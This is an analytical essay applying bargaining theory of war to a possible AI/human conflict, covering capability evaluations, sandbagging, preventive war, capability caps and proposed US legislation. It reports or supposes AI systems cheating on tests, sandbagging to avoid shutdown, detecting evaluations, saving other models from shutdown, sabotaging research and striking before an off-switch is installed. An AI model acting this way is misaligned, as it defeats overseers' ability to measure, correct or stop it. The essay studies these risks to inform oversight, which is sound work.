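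This is why Goldstein wants tests of the abilities that matter in war. They might cover breaking into and defending networks, acquiring computing power, surviving an attempted shutdown, and coordinating while under attack. They would also have to measure human abilities, because p, the AI's chance of winning, depends as much on how quickly humans can cut power to a data center, or how well they can run a hospital without computers, as on what the AI can do.

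Such tests are also risky, because testers have to let an AI system practice the abilities they want to measure. The Hugging Face attack grew out of hacking exercises, and OpenAI did not intend it. It revealed more about how hundreds of agents divide up work under pressure than METR's original tasks could have.

### Looking inside AI, and rehearsing the war

Interpretability research, which studies how AI systems work inside, might reveal abilities that a system doesn't show in tests. In practice, evaluators have relied heavily on the simpler method of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR had an AI review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, although the review also caught it cheating in many cases. OpenAI's answers to a checklist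 gave METR further confidence that the results weren't misleading.

This approach depends on the model writing down what it is really doing, the company answering honestly, and the AI reviewer being reliable. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack also worried about the reliability of the AI model that helped them.

Humans may learn to read an AI system's plans, whereas states have no comparable way of reading an enemy's thoughts. Hammond and colleagues list the potential transparency of AI agents among the things that could reduce conflict. But the AI would still have to guess how determined human leaders are, so this transparency would correct only the human estimate of p.

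Goldstein also suggests wargaming, in which players act out a conflict to see how it might go. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly in particular actions, and the differences depended on the model and how the researchers set up the simulation. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

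Those models are old, and newer ones might imitate people better. The larger problem is that they were playing human officials. To learn about an AI/human war, the AI would have to play a side with its own interests, and the game's designers would have to guess what those interests were and what that side could do. Nobody knows how likely each side would be to win, and a wargame can't establish that. It could still be an inexpensive way to reduce overconfidence, since an official who has just lost to an AI in an exercise will find it harder to believe that humans are certain to win.

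### Tests that a capable AI would want to fail

All of these tools rely on the AI trying to perform well. An AI that expects to be shut down if it scores high has a reason to sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability. Mohseni models this as a game and finds that safe systems have this reason as much as dangerous ones do.

In the game, an AI is either highly capable or not, and either aligned with humans or misaligned, and the two traits are independent. A highly capable AI can show its ability or hide it, but hiding reduces its payoff. Testers detect hiding with probability η. Humans then see the test result and decide whether to halt the AI or let it continue. Continuing is worth V to the AI, and humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, because the risk that it is misaligned outweighs the benefits.

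Humans halt a capable AI that shows its ability, and it gets nothing. If it hides its ability, it continues with probability 1 − η, where η is the chance that it is halted anyway. An AI that values continuing at V therefore hides whenever what it gives up to hide is worth less than (1 − η)V, whether or not it is aligned. Humans may anticipate this and still let AIs with low scores continue, provided that highly capable AIs are rare enough.

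An invented example shows how little the test achieves when highly capable AIs hide their abilities. Suppose that 30 percent of AI systems are highly capable, half of those are misaligned, and testers catch one hider in five. Humans gain 1 from an ordinary AI or a capable aligned one, and lose 3 from a capable misaligned one. If every AI took the test honestly, humans would halt the capable ones and gain 0.7 on average. If all the capable ones hide, humans halt only those they catch, and the average gain falls to 0.46. A low score then lowers the chance that an AI is highly capable only from 30 percent to about 26 percent, and it does not show whether the AI is aligned.

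In this way, a rule meant to keep humans safe could cause an information failure. If an AI has a 50 percent chance of winning a war but has fooled humans into thinking its chance is 20 percent, the gap is 0.3, too wide for a deal when d = 0.2. The AI could try to close the gap by revealing its strength, but after it had hidden its ability for months, humans might think it was bluffing. Or they might believe it and treat the concealment as proof of hostility, which would be a mistake in Mohseni's game because the aligned systems hide their ability too.

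The result assumes that every AI in the game wants to continue and that none minds deceiving its testers. A system that cared enough about honesty, or didn't mind being halted, would show what it could do. Developers can try to train such systems, but they can't use the test to find out whether they have succeeded.

Some evidence suggests that models can sandbag. *AI Sandbagging*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues (2025), showed that language models could follow instructions to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping up their scores on other subjects. To do this on its own initiative, a model would also have to know when it was being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, by Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), found that when given one record from a test and one from real use, the best model studied identified the test about 83 percent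 of the time, compared with about 92 percent for humans. The agents in the Hugging Face attack certainly knew they were being tested, since they went looking for the scoring system, but they were trying to score higher than they deserved, not to hide their abilities.

Better detection would help only up to a point. If testers caught 80 percent of the AIs that hid their capabilities, an AI would still gain from hiding if doing so set it back by less than 0.2V. Heavier punishment may not help much either because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has little to fear from further penalties. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt an AI on capability alone. A capable AI would have more reason to be open if the result could be closer supervision or restricted access, with some chance of continuing. Developers would then have to accept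 the risk of keeping a powerful system running.

### Who would believe the results?

An accurate test won't help prevent war if one side thinks it is rigged, and humans have trouble convincing even each other that a test can be trusted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which affects how fast AI might gain power. METR had unusually good access and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to disclose the removal, but outside readers still have to take much of the argument on trust. Even METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret what they had seen.

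That assessment involved only humans. An AI with its own goals would have good reason to doubt a test designed by the company that owned it, particularly if the company wanted to persuade it that resistance was hopeless. Humans would have as much reason to doubt an AI's report on itself. A credible test would probably need methods that both sides could inspect and results that both could reproduce. It would also have to give the AI reliable information about human strength, much of which governments keep secret.

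Salib and Goldstein support giving AI systems rights to own property and make contracts, but they oppose a comprehensive right to privacy. An AI could use privacy to hide the development of new capabilities, which would make its strength harder for humans to estimate and violent conflict more likely. This argument considers only human safety, and they allow that the welfare of AI systems may matter too. If AI systems don't value privacy for its own sake, denying it to them may do them no harm.

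The argument is sound but incomplete, because inspection also reveals weaknesses. Humans who could see everything an AI did would know where to strike it. Knowing this, the AI might resist inspection even if it had no plans to attack. States face the same difficulty when they negotiate over weapons inspections. It might work better to let humans inspect an AI's abilities and its use of computing power, but not its negotiating position in every business deal. This narrower rule is consistent with Salib and Goldstein's view, since they object only to comprehensive privacy.

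### When knowing more makes things worse

More information can leave a player worse off even when it is accurate and everyone believes it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) constructs a game in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak and an attacker can't tell which. The attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. Each cell of the table gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

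| Attacker's choice | Payoffs if the defender is strong | Payoffs if the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

An attacker that doesn't know the defender's strength can expect a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor attack and 1 from not attacking. So it makes a minor attack, and the defender gets a payoff of 2.

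Now suppose there is also an adviser who knows the defender's strength, can prove it in public, and wants to help the defender. If the defender is strong, the adviser announces it and the attacker doesn't attack. An attacker that hears no announcement therefore concludes that the defender is weak and makes a major attack. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −3.5. The adviser would do better to promise never to speak, but unless the promise is binding, it will always be tempted to announce a strong defender's strength.

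In this game the adviser is an AI, but a public institute that tested human defenses against AI attack would face the same temptation. Countries with good defenses would want their results published, so an AI system could infer that countries without published results had weak defenses.

Keeping the information private doesn't always help. Mattsson and colleagues describe another game in which the adviser speaks only to the defender. For any given move by the attacker, the defender does better with the advice. But the attacker knows the defender will have it and switches to a different move, so the defender gets a payoff of 2 instead of the 3 it would have had without the advice. These examples are constructed and don't show how often such cases arise in practice, but they are a reason against publishing every result on the assumption that openness is always safer.

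Accurate measurement could also give humans a reason to start a preventive war. Suppose a trusted series of tests showed that AI's chance of winning a war was 20 percent this year and would be 60 percent in two years. Humans and AI would agree on the odds, and a deal that both preferred to war would exist today. But humans would also know that they would lose their advantage within two years, and that they had a better chance of winning if they attacked before then.

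## Would capping capability growth remove the motive to strike first?

A side that attacks because it expects to be weaker later is starting a preventive war. It may do so even if it is content with today's terms and knows exactly how strong its enemy is, because nobody can assure it that those terms will last. To address this, Goldstein proposes capping how fast AI capabilities may grow and banning recursive self-improvement.

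### Why a declining side may attack now

Suppose humans and an AI have to divide a pot worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight this year, the winner takes both pots, minus the 20% that the war destroys. Humans would win with probability 0.7 this year but only 0.1 next year. Fighting this year is therefore worth 2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.12 to humans.

If humans keep the peace, the most the AI can give them this year is everything there is to divide, which is worth 1. Next year, it won't need to offer them more than the 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 they could expect from fighting then. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.08 to humans, so they do better by attacking now.

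The AI would rather avoid this war, from which it expects only 2 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.48. It would gladly promise humans a fifth of next year's pot, which would give them 1.2 in total and leave it with 0.8. But once it had a 90 percent chance of winning, nothing would make it keep that promise. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the same problem between states. The rising state wants to give a guarantee and the declining state wants to accept it, but both know that it will soon be worthless.

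A cap makes the promise less necessary. If it keeps humans' chance of winning next year above 0.15, peace can be worth more than 1 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 1.12, and a deal is possible again. The AI's chance of winning could still rise from 30 percent to almost 85 percent, so the cap has to limit the shift in power but not stop all growth.

The figure of 0.15 depends on who sets the terms and how far ahead the two sides look. If humans could make the final offer next year, they would leave the AI 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and keep 0.28. Peace would then be worth 1.28 to them, and they would have no reason to attack even without a cap. But if there were a third year with the same odds, war now would be worth 3 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.68 and peace 1 + 0.28 + 0.28 = 1.56, so they would have a reason to attack.

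Powell works out the case in which the bargaining never ends, the declining side makes the offers, and both sides care about the distant future. War follows if the declining side's chance of winning falls in a single step by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the pot that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the pot, that limit is 0.25. Humans who start at 0.7 would then need a cap that kept their chance at 0.45 or higher, a far stricter requirement than 0.15. If the AI set the terms in every later round, even a small decline could eventually be worth fighting over. The model is therefore a good reason to have a cap, but it is little help in choosing the level.

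### Size, speed and sudden jumps

Goldstein takes much of his account of dangerous power shifts from the political scientist Jack Levy. In Levy's view, a declining side compares what it would lose by waiting with what it would lose by fighting now. It would lose more by waiting when the expected shift is large, and its motive to attack is much weaker if the rising side is unlikely to overtake it. Fighting now looks better when the declining side is confident of winning.

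That last factor makes human overconfidence more dangerous. In the two-year example, humans who put their present chance of winning at 0.6 would expect 0.96 from war and 1.08 from peace, so they would accept peace. If they overestimated that chance as 0.7, they would attack.

The speed of the shift in power matters as well as its size. In an example with ten yearly pots, humans make the offers, and their chance of winning a war falls from 0.7 to 0.1. War in the first year is worth 10 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 5.6 to them. To keep the peace, they must leave the AI at least as much as it could get by waiting for its best moment to attack.

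If the whole shift arrives in the second year, the AI's best time to fight is that year, when war is worth 9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 6.48 to it. Humans could keep only 3.52, so they attack at once. If humans' chance of winning falls by an equal amount each year, the AI's best time to fight is the fourth year, when it has an even chance of winning the seven remaining pots and war is worth 7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.8 to it. Humans can then keep 7.2 and have no reason to attack, although they end up equally weak in both cases.

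Levy adds two reasons, beyond the arithmetic, why the speed of a rival's rise matters. Leaders treat a fast rise as a sign of how far the rival will eventually rise, and they have less time to arm, find allies or reach an accommodation.

The historical cases mostly involve a date after which the enemy would be stronger. Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of growing Athenian power. Some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from getting stronger through army and railway reforms due to be finished by 1917. Levy's other examples include the trans-Siberian railway in 1904, Czech arms sales to Egypt in 1955, and Iraq's nuclear program, which Israel tried to stop by bombing a reactor in 1981.

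This is suggestive, but the list leaves out rising powers that nobody attacked, such as the United States, which overtook Britain without a war. The Israeli raid was also a single strike rather than a sustained war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that large, rapid shifts in economic power are extremely rare among states. So there is little direct evidence of what states do when a rival's whole economy quickly pulls ahead, which may be the closest parallel to fast growth in AI.

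Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps, and cites Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996). Fearon models two states that bargain over territory, where gaining land improves a state's odds of winning a later war. If those odds change smoothly with the amount of land, there is no war. One state takes land gradually, each time taking as much as the other will accept without fighting. But if crossing a river or a mountain range brings a sudden military advantage, the state that would have to give up the crossing may fight instead.

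In that model, a jump of any size can lead to war if the states are patient enough. Powell shows that this result depends on how Fearon counts the losses from war, which become negligible beside the endless future benefits. If war instead destroys a fixed share of those benefits, the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d), again 0.25 in the example. Powell doubts that rivers and mountains often produce a jump that large.

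### How fast could AI's odds change?

Growth in AI capabilities is partly predictable. Language models make fewer errors in predicting text as developers use more data and computing power, and each tenfold increase cuts the error by a similar proportion. Goldstein notes that this pattern has held over many orders of magnitude, which gives companies a financial reason to keep spending. But the pattern doesn't measure the odds of winning a war.

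He also relies on a 2022 paper in which Jason Wei and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power suddenly became able to do tasks they had previously failed. Other researchers have since questioned how many of these "emergent" jumps are real, because a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can make smooth progress look sudden. Suppose a task has ten steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will finish the task about 11 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it will finish about 35 percent of the time, and at 95 percent, about 60 percent.

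This objection is more reassuring about tests than about war. Many attacks also require every step in a chain to work, so an AI's chance of carrying one out could rise by nearly 50 points while each separate skill improved by only 15 points. Predicting the jump wouldn't remove the danger either, since the danger exists in the two-year example even though both sides know exactly what is coming.

Recursive self-improvement could make AI capabilities grow even faster, and AI already does some AI research. For example, OpenAI's agents now complete almost half of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

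That doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating, which depends on whether AI systems get better at research faster than the remaining problems get harder. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) used a mathematical model to argue that there are important limits on what an agent can gain by modifying itself. The argument covers an agent that rewrites itself to predict the world better, but an AI company can also add chips, data and experiments. The paper gives a reason to doubt that ability could explode without limit, but much smaller gains would be enough to shift the odds of a war by 25 points.

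### What a cap would have to limit

Under the model, removing the motive to strike first requires limiting changes in the odds of winning, and capping the abilities of each AI system would only partly do that. A company could keep its best AI model exactly as capable as it is now and run a thousand times as many copies. AI systems could also acquire more robots, money and control of infrastructure. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI an unsupervised right to reproduce because copying an AI is as easy as copying and pasting, so the AI population could quickly outgrow humanity by orders of magnitude. A useful cap would therefore have to cover the number of AI systems and their resources as well as their abilities.

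The odds also depend on human strength. If humans secured their power grids and computer networks as fast as AI improved, AI could become much more capable without changing the balance of power much. Limiting the speed of AI's growth would give humans time to do this, so the argument supports slower growth more than a permanent ceiling.

Even a perfect cap would leave another motive for striking first. If surprise is a large advantage, each side may attack because it fears that the other is about to. Suppose humans and AI are equally strong, whichever attacks first wins 65 percent of the time, and war destroys 20 percent of what they are fighting over. Each side then expects 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the original total from striking first. No division can give both sides that much, so peace is unstable even though neither is getting stronger. Powell's general condition is that peace fails when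 a side's probability of winning is more than d/(1 − d) higher if it strikes first than if it is struck first, where d is the share that war destroys.

Cyberattacks at machine speed, or cutting the power to a data center before the AI can respond, might give an advantage to whoever strikes first. A cap on capability growth would not help with this, but backup systems and dispersed infrastructure might, because they would make a surprise attack less decisive.

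### Bargaining over the cap itself

While humans can still switch AI systems off, they can impose a cap without the AI's consent. After that, the two sides have to bargain over a cap, which is difficult because any agreement changes how strong each side will be in the next negotiation. Powell and Goldstein both compare such disputes to the one over the Golan Heights in 1967, where control of the high ground between Israel and Syria would itself have been a military advantage.

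Goldstein thinks there is no obvious compromise over a right to self-improve, because a limited right would still bring a limited shift in power. Fearon's result suggests this is too pessimistic, since two sides can settle small shifts peacefully. Humans could release computing power for AI research in small amounts and stop if the balance of power moved too far.

The same model shows how such a peace could go badly for humans. The concessions tend to end in a stable, roughly equal division when extra resources improve a side's odds of winning only a little, but if the improvement is large, the side that starts ahead can take everything, or nearly everything, over many rounds without a war. Self-improvement could easily have that larger effect if each advance made the next one easier, and humans might then end up with almost nothing despite having agreed to every step.

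Salib and Goldstein want AI to have rights to property and contracts, but they would refuse it a right to self-improve. They point out that rapid self-improvement would weaken human promises too, because humans who expected AI to become dramatically stronger would have more reason to take back the rights they had granted before it was too late.

An off-switch is harder to divide into small steps. Suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of winning a war, and a reliable off-switch would reduce that to zero. The AI is now the declining side, and the shift of 0.3 exceeds Powell's threshold of 0.25. An AI that cared enough about the distant future would therefore do better to fight before the switch was in place. Humans could reduce this danger by phasing in the switch over a long period, or avoid it by installing the switch while the AI was still too weak to resist.

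Mohseni has a related result about AI systems that care about humans to some extent. Call the weight an AI gives to human welfare, as opposed to its own goal, α. It runs from 0 to 1. Suppose ρ is the chance that humans would use full control to correct the AI, g is the value the AI gets from pursuing its goal, and c is the weight humans give to having control. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it will leave humans better off than before AI only if

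α ≥ ρg/(ρg + c).

With g = 1 and c = 0.5, the AI needs an α of about 0.17 to accept oversight if humans would correct it one time in ten, but about 0.64 if they would do so nine times in ten. The more likely humans are to correct the AI, the more it has to care about people before it will accept their oversight. An AI's willingness to accept a switch that nobody expects to use is therefore weak evidence that it would accept one that people would use.

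### The price of stopping

A cap can prevent a war and still waste a great deal. In Mohseni's Proposition 5, humans and AI first agree on how to divide what they produce. Humans can then keep that agreement in force by halting the development of more capable and independent AI, or they can let development continue and negotiate again with a stronger AI. They will halt development if they expect the second agreement to leave them with less than the first.

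Suppose the first agreement gives humans 60 and the AI 20. Further growth would raise the total from 80 to 200, but the AI would then be strong enough to hold humans to 40, so humans halt growth. Both sides would be better off if growth continued and humans got 80 and the AI 120, but humans can't count on getting their 80. Mohseni proves that if the AI could bind itself to a share in advance, humans would never halt growth that could benefit both sides.

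An AI that cares somewhat about humans may not solve the problem, and could make humans more reluctant to go on. Mohseni computed an example with many combinations of later AI independence and bargaining power. When the AI gave no weight to human welfare, humans called a wasteful halt in 65 percent of the combinations. With a weight of 0.8, the figure rose to 86 percent, because the AI had given humans a better first agreement and they had more to protect. It fell to 43 percent at 0.99 and to zero just above 0.995. These percentages depend on the numbers Mohseni chose and are not forecasts.

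The obvious answer is to make the AI's promises binding, but this is difficult because the arrangement would have to constrain an AI that may later be clever enough to defeat it. Its terms would also reflect how strong each side was when they signed. Mohseni therefore recommends building such arrangements while humans can still stop development. A cap could give humans time to do this, and they would give up less if they could lift it once they had a promise they could trust.

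Growth can be a reason for peace, and a strict cap would remove that reason. In the two-year example, suppose AI progress would make next year's pot larger, but humans would lose that increase if they won a war this year. If the pot grew by more than half, humans' 8 percent of it would be worth over 0.12, and peace would be worth more to them than war even without a cap. Over a longer period, growth would have to be much greater to have this effect. Stopping AI progress would still give up some of what the two sides could otherwise share, including medicines and cheaper goods.

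Who gains from a cap also depends on its timing. If humans stop the shift while their chance of winning is 0.7, they can expect between 56 and 76 percent of the pot, which is the bargaining range. If they wait until their chance is 0.2, they can expect only 16 to 36 percent, and the cap would make that poor position permanent.

A capability cap may be worse than no cap if people expect it to fail. Chips and research ideas could accumulate while the cap was in force, and ending it could then release several years of progress at once. Growth that would otherwise have been gradual would become the sudden jump that the cap was meant to prevent, and humans would have a reason to attack shortly before the cap ended. The case for a cap therefore depends partly on whether governments could enforce it for long enough.

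### Would AI want to improve itself?

People usually assume that AI would resist a cap, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more ability. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for this reason that AIs that can improve themselves probably will. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, uses the standard case for AI risk to argue the opposite. If a more capable AI with different goals is dangerous to humans, it is also dangerous to the AI that creates it.

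Giving the new system the same training would not remove the danger. Salib imagines an AI that humans rewarded for making paper clips, but which came to value bending metal into the right shape. It trains a successor on the same reward, but the successor finds that casting is faster and comes to value that instead. The two then compete for metal. Exact copies could also be rivals if each cared only about the clips it made. Running on faster hardware would be safer, but the AI might have to build a chip factory, which humans would probably notice.

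The outcome depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities. Salib expects it to understand the danger first, since most people can do that. Improving AI is harder, since only a few people can do it. Making a more capable system share one's goals is hardest, since nobody has done it yet. An AI that gained these abilities in that order would stop at roughly human level until it had solved the last problem. Salib also thinks AIs could keep to a joint pause more easily than humans, because they might be able to inspect one another's code or predict what their own copies would do.

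If this is right, humans and AI share an interest in a cap, and the bargain is less hostile than Goldstein fears. But the argument applies only to an AI that pursues its own goals and decides for itself whether to build a successor. Salib concedes that humans could push AI to superhuman levels themselves, perhaps using AI tools that don't understand their own goals. OpenAI's agents already do research that helps build later models, because the company assigns it to them. A reluctance to self-improve won't slow this research unless the agents refuse the work or deliberately do it badly.

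The evidence that AIs see one another as rivals is also weak. Some models have tried to save other models from shutdown, and some agents have given up their own test runs to help their copies, unlike Salib's competing paper-clip makers. But none of them was dealing with a more capable successor, so these cases don't refute the argument.

Salib suggests that AIs might try to stop humans from building better systems, partly because companies retire old models when new ones arrive. They could corrupt data, insert bugs or produce false results that lead researchers to dead ends. This might slow the growth in AI power, but humans who discovered it would have good reason to treat it as an attack.

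An AI's caution about improving itself would last only until it learned how to make a successor share its goals. If it learned this before humans did, it could resume improving itself while its goals still conflicted with theirs. Humans would be safer if they used the pause to solve the problem first, but AI companies would have to pause too, and Salib's argument gives them no new reason to do so.

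## Could a cap on AI capabilities be enforced?

For now, enforcing a cap mostly means regulating companies, because AI systems don't yet build their successors by themselves and only a few firms train the strongest models. The proposals differ in what a regulator would measure, and therefore in how a company could cheat.

### A ceiling on training compute

Training compute is the simplest thing to check. It is the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators can detect and count the AI chips that do these calculations, suppliers can refuse to sell them to particular buyers, and very few firms make them, as Sastry, Heim and Belfield argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

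A regulator could compare the total computation a company reports with the number of chips it used and how long they ran. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed and perhaps 40 percent of that in training. At the training rate, about 2,900 H100s would take 100 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ FLOP as one test of which developers should face mandatory audits, though not as a ceiling.

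A fixed cap on training compute becomes less strict as algorithms improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, a cap held at 10²⁵ operations for two years would by then allow models as good as those that need eight times as much compute today. Across the plausible range, the factor is about 3 to 28.

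Progress may be faster now. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. If the time it takes for compute requirements to halve had also dropped from eight months to four, those requirements would fall by a factor of 64 in two years.

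Regulators could keep lowering the ceiling, but they would have to detect smaller and smaller projects. After two years at the eight-month rate, a company could do the work of those 2,900 chips with about 360. Companies could also stay under a ceiling by training a small model on a larger one's answers, or by letting a finished model reason longer before it replies. Anthropic's own framework calls for yearly reviews of the threshold and an eventual switch to tests of capability.

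### Limiting the rate of improvement

A limit on the speed of progress comes closer to what the theory of preventive war calls for, but speed is harder to measure. A regulator would have to test each new model and compare it with the last. METR's plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, covers almost four doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current rate. That is too imprecise to enforce a limit of one doubling a year. Companies could also tune their models to do badly on the official tests, and a capable AI might hide its abilities on its own.

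A regulator could instead limit the resources that go into research. Under a plan from California's governor, described in Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the state could cap how much computing power a company uses to have AI systems do AI research. Inspectors would have to tell research from ordinary use, which could be difficult because an agent fixing a customer's code and an agent improving the next model may run on the same chips and do similar things. A company could also disguise experiments as customer work or rent chips elsewhere. A temporary pause, the first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would be blunter but easier to check. During the pause, companies might have to use all their compute to run models and none to improve them.

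*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* argues for caps that rise at an adjustable rate, because nobody knows exactly when slower progress would be most valuable, and a complete pause might come too early for people to learn much about the dangers.

### Making AI wait before it builds its successor

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes requiring a company that has trained a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would at first be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it.

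Amodei points out that AI has helped build AI for years, for instance by writing code that filters training data, so a complete ban on its involvement would make little sense. A waiting period avoids the need to decide how much help is too much. Inspectors would need to know when training ended and which model did which work afterward, which they could learn from company records if companies kept them honestly. Michael Sellitto, an Anthropic policy official, accepts that the waiting period would need a way to verify it, according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026).

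Companies would try to exploit the vagueness of the word "significantly". They could improve a model in many steps, each too small to start the countdown, or delay declaring a model finished while their researchers used it.

Even a perfectly enforced wait might achieve little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) models a wait of 60 to 90 days that covers every small improvement from January 2027. The median estimated delay is about two months for the full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, though the ranges are very wide. The delays are short partly because companies could keep using the previous model during the wait.

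Anthropic has committed to waiting only 14 days, as an experiment. Lifland expects this to delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company keeps it up. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer lame. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Lifland views the offer more favorably, partly because the company would be practicing a technique it may need later.

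### Banning systems above a certain level

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligence permanently. Their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also counts. A new federal agency would monitor AI systems and supervise the destruction of any that met either definition. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison.

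The first definition might apply to AI that companies already have, though a court would have to decide what counted as matching humans. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in July that the leading labs were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. The sponsors' press release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes systems that exceed humans in most domains, a higher bar than matching them in many.

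The second definition fits the danger better, but nobody can test it directly. A regulator can't examine a system before it exists, so the regulator would have to either stop training based on a prediction or test the model at intervals during training.

NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes a conditional cap that Amodei has suggested. A model that reached a set level of capability could advance further only with evidence that it had particular safety properties. This would preserve more of the benefits of progress than a permanent ban, but people would have to agree on what safety evidence is good enough. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments about this while the science of risk assessment is so immature, and he prefers to limit the compute used for AI research.

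### What governments and companies have offered

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and some hoped one would never be needed. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Google employee Danny Sawyer thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed because having a plan would be better than panicking.

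In September, six leading technology executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that concentrates on measures such as safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Amodei's November plan goes further. Besides the waiting period, he wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and to let the government block training or deployment that poses an unacceptable risk. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, though Lifland's model suggests that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues.

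Several bills would make limits binding. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, and *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) covers a narrower one.

| Bill | Power over AI capabilities | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Make companies set and keep to bounds on capability growth, or on what goes into development; require human oversight | Government evaluators inside companies |
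| MONITOR Act | Refuse permission to release an advanced model | Independent verification organizations |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organizations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident | Department of Homeland Security |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced AI until rules exist | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

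Only the SAFE AI Act would directly limit the rate of growth, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held, time horizons would double five times before then. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves a gap for incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The act covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing.

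None of these bills is law. Democrats will control Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame et al., *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They would still need Republican votes to override a presidential veto, and Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. California could move sooner. Its legislature returns on December 7, and Wiblin reports that the incoming governor has promised to carry the plan forward.

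### Whom would a cap serve, and does anyone need one?

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was asking for rules that would serve its own business. There is some reason for suspicion, because Anthropic had earlier circulated a draft federal bill that arguably made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

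Still, the objection applies to some caps more than others. A costly licensing process favors companies with large legal departments. A waiting period hurts the leader most, since rivals can use the time to catch up. Anthropic's proposed audit thresholds would exempt small developers. The more serious worry is that companies will shape the details until a cap no longer restricts them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks companies could easily game risk reports. He also says that outside evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

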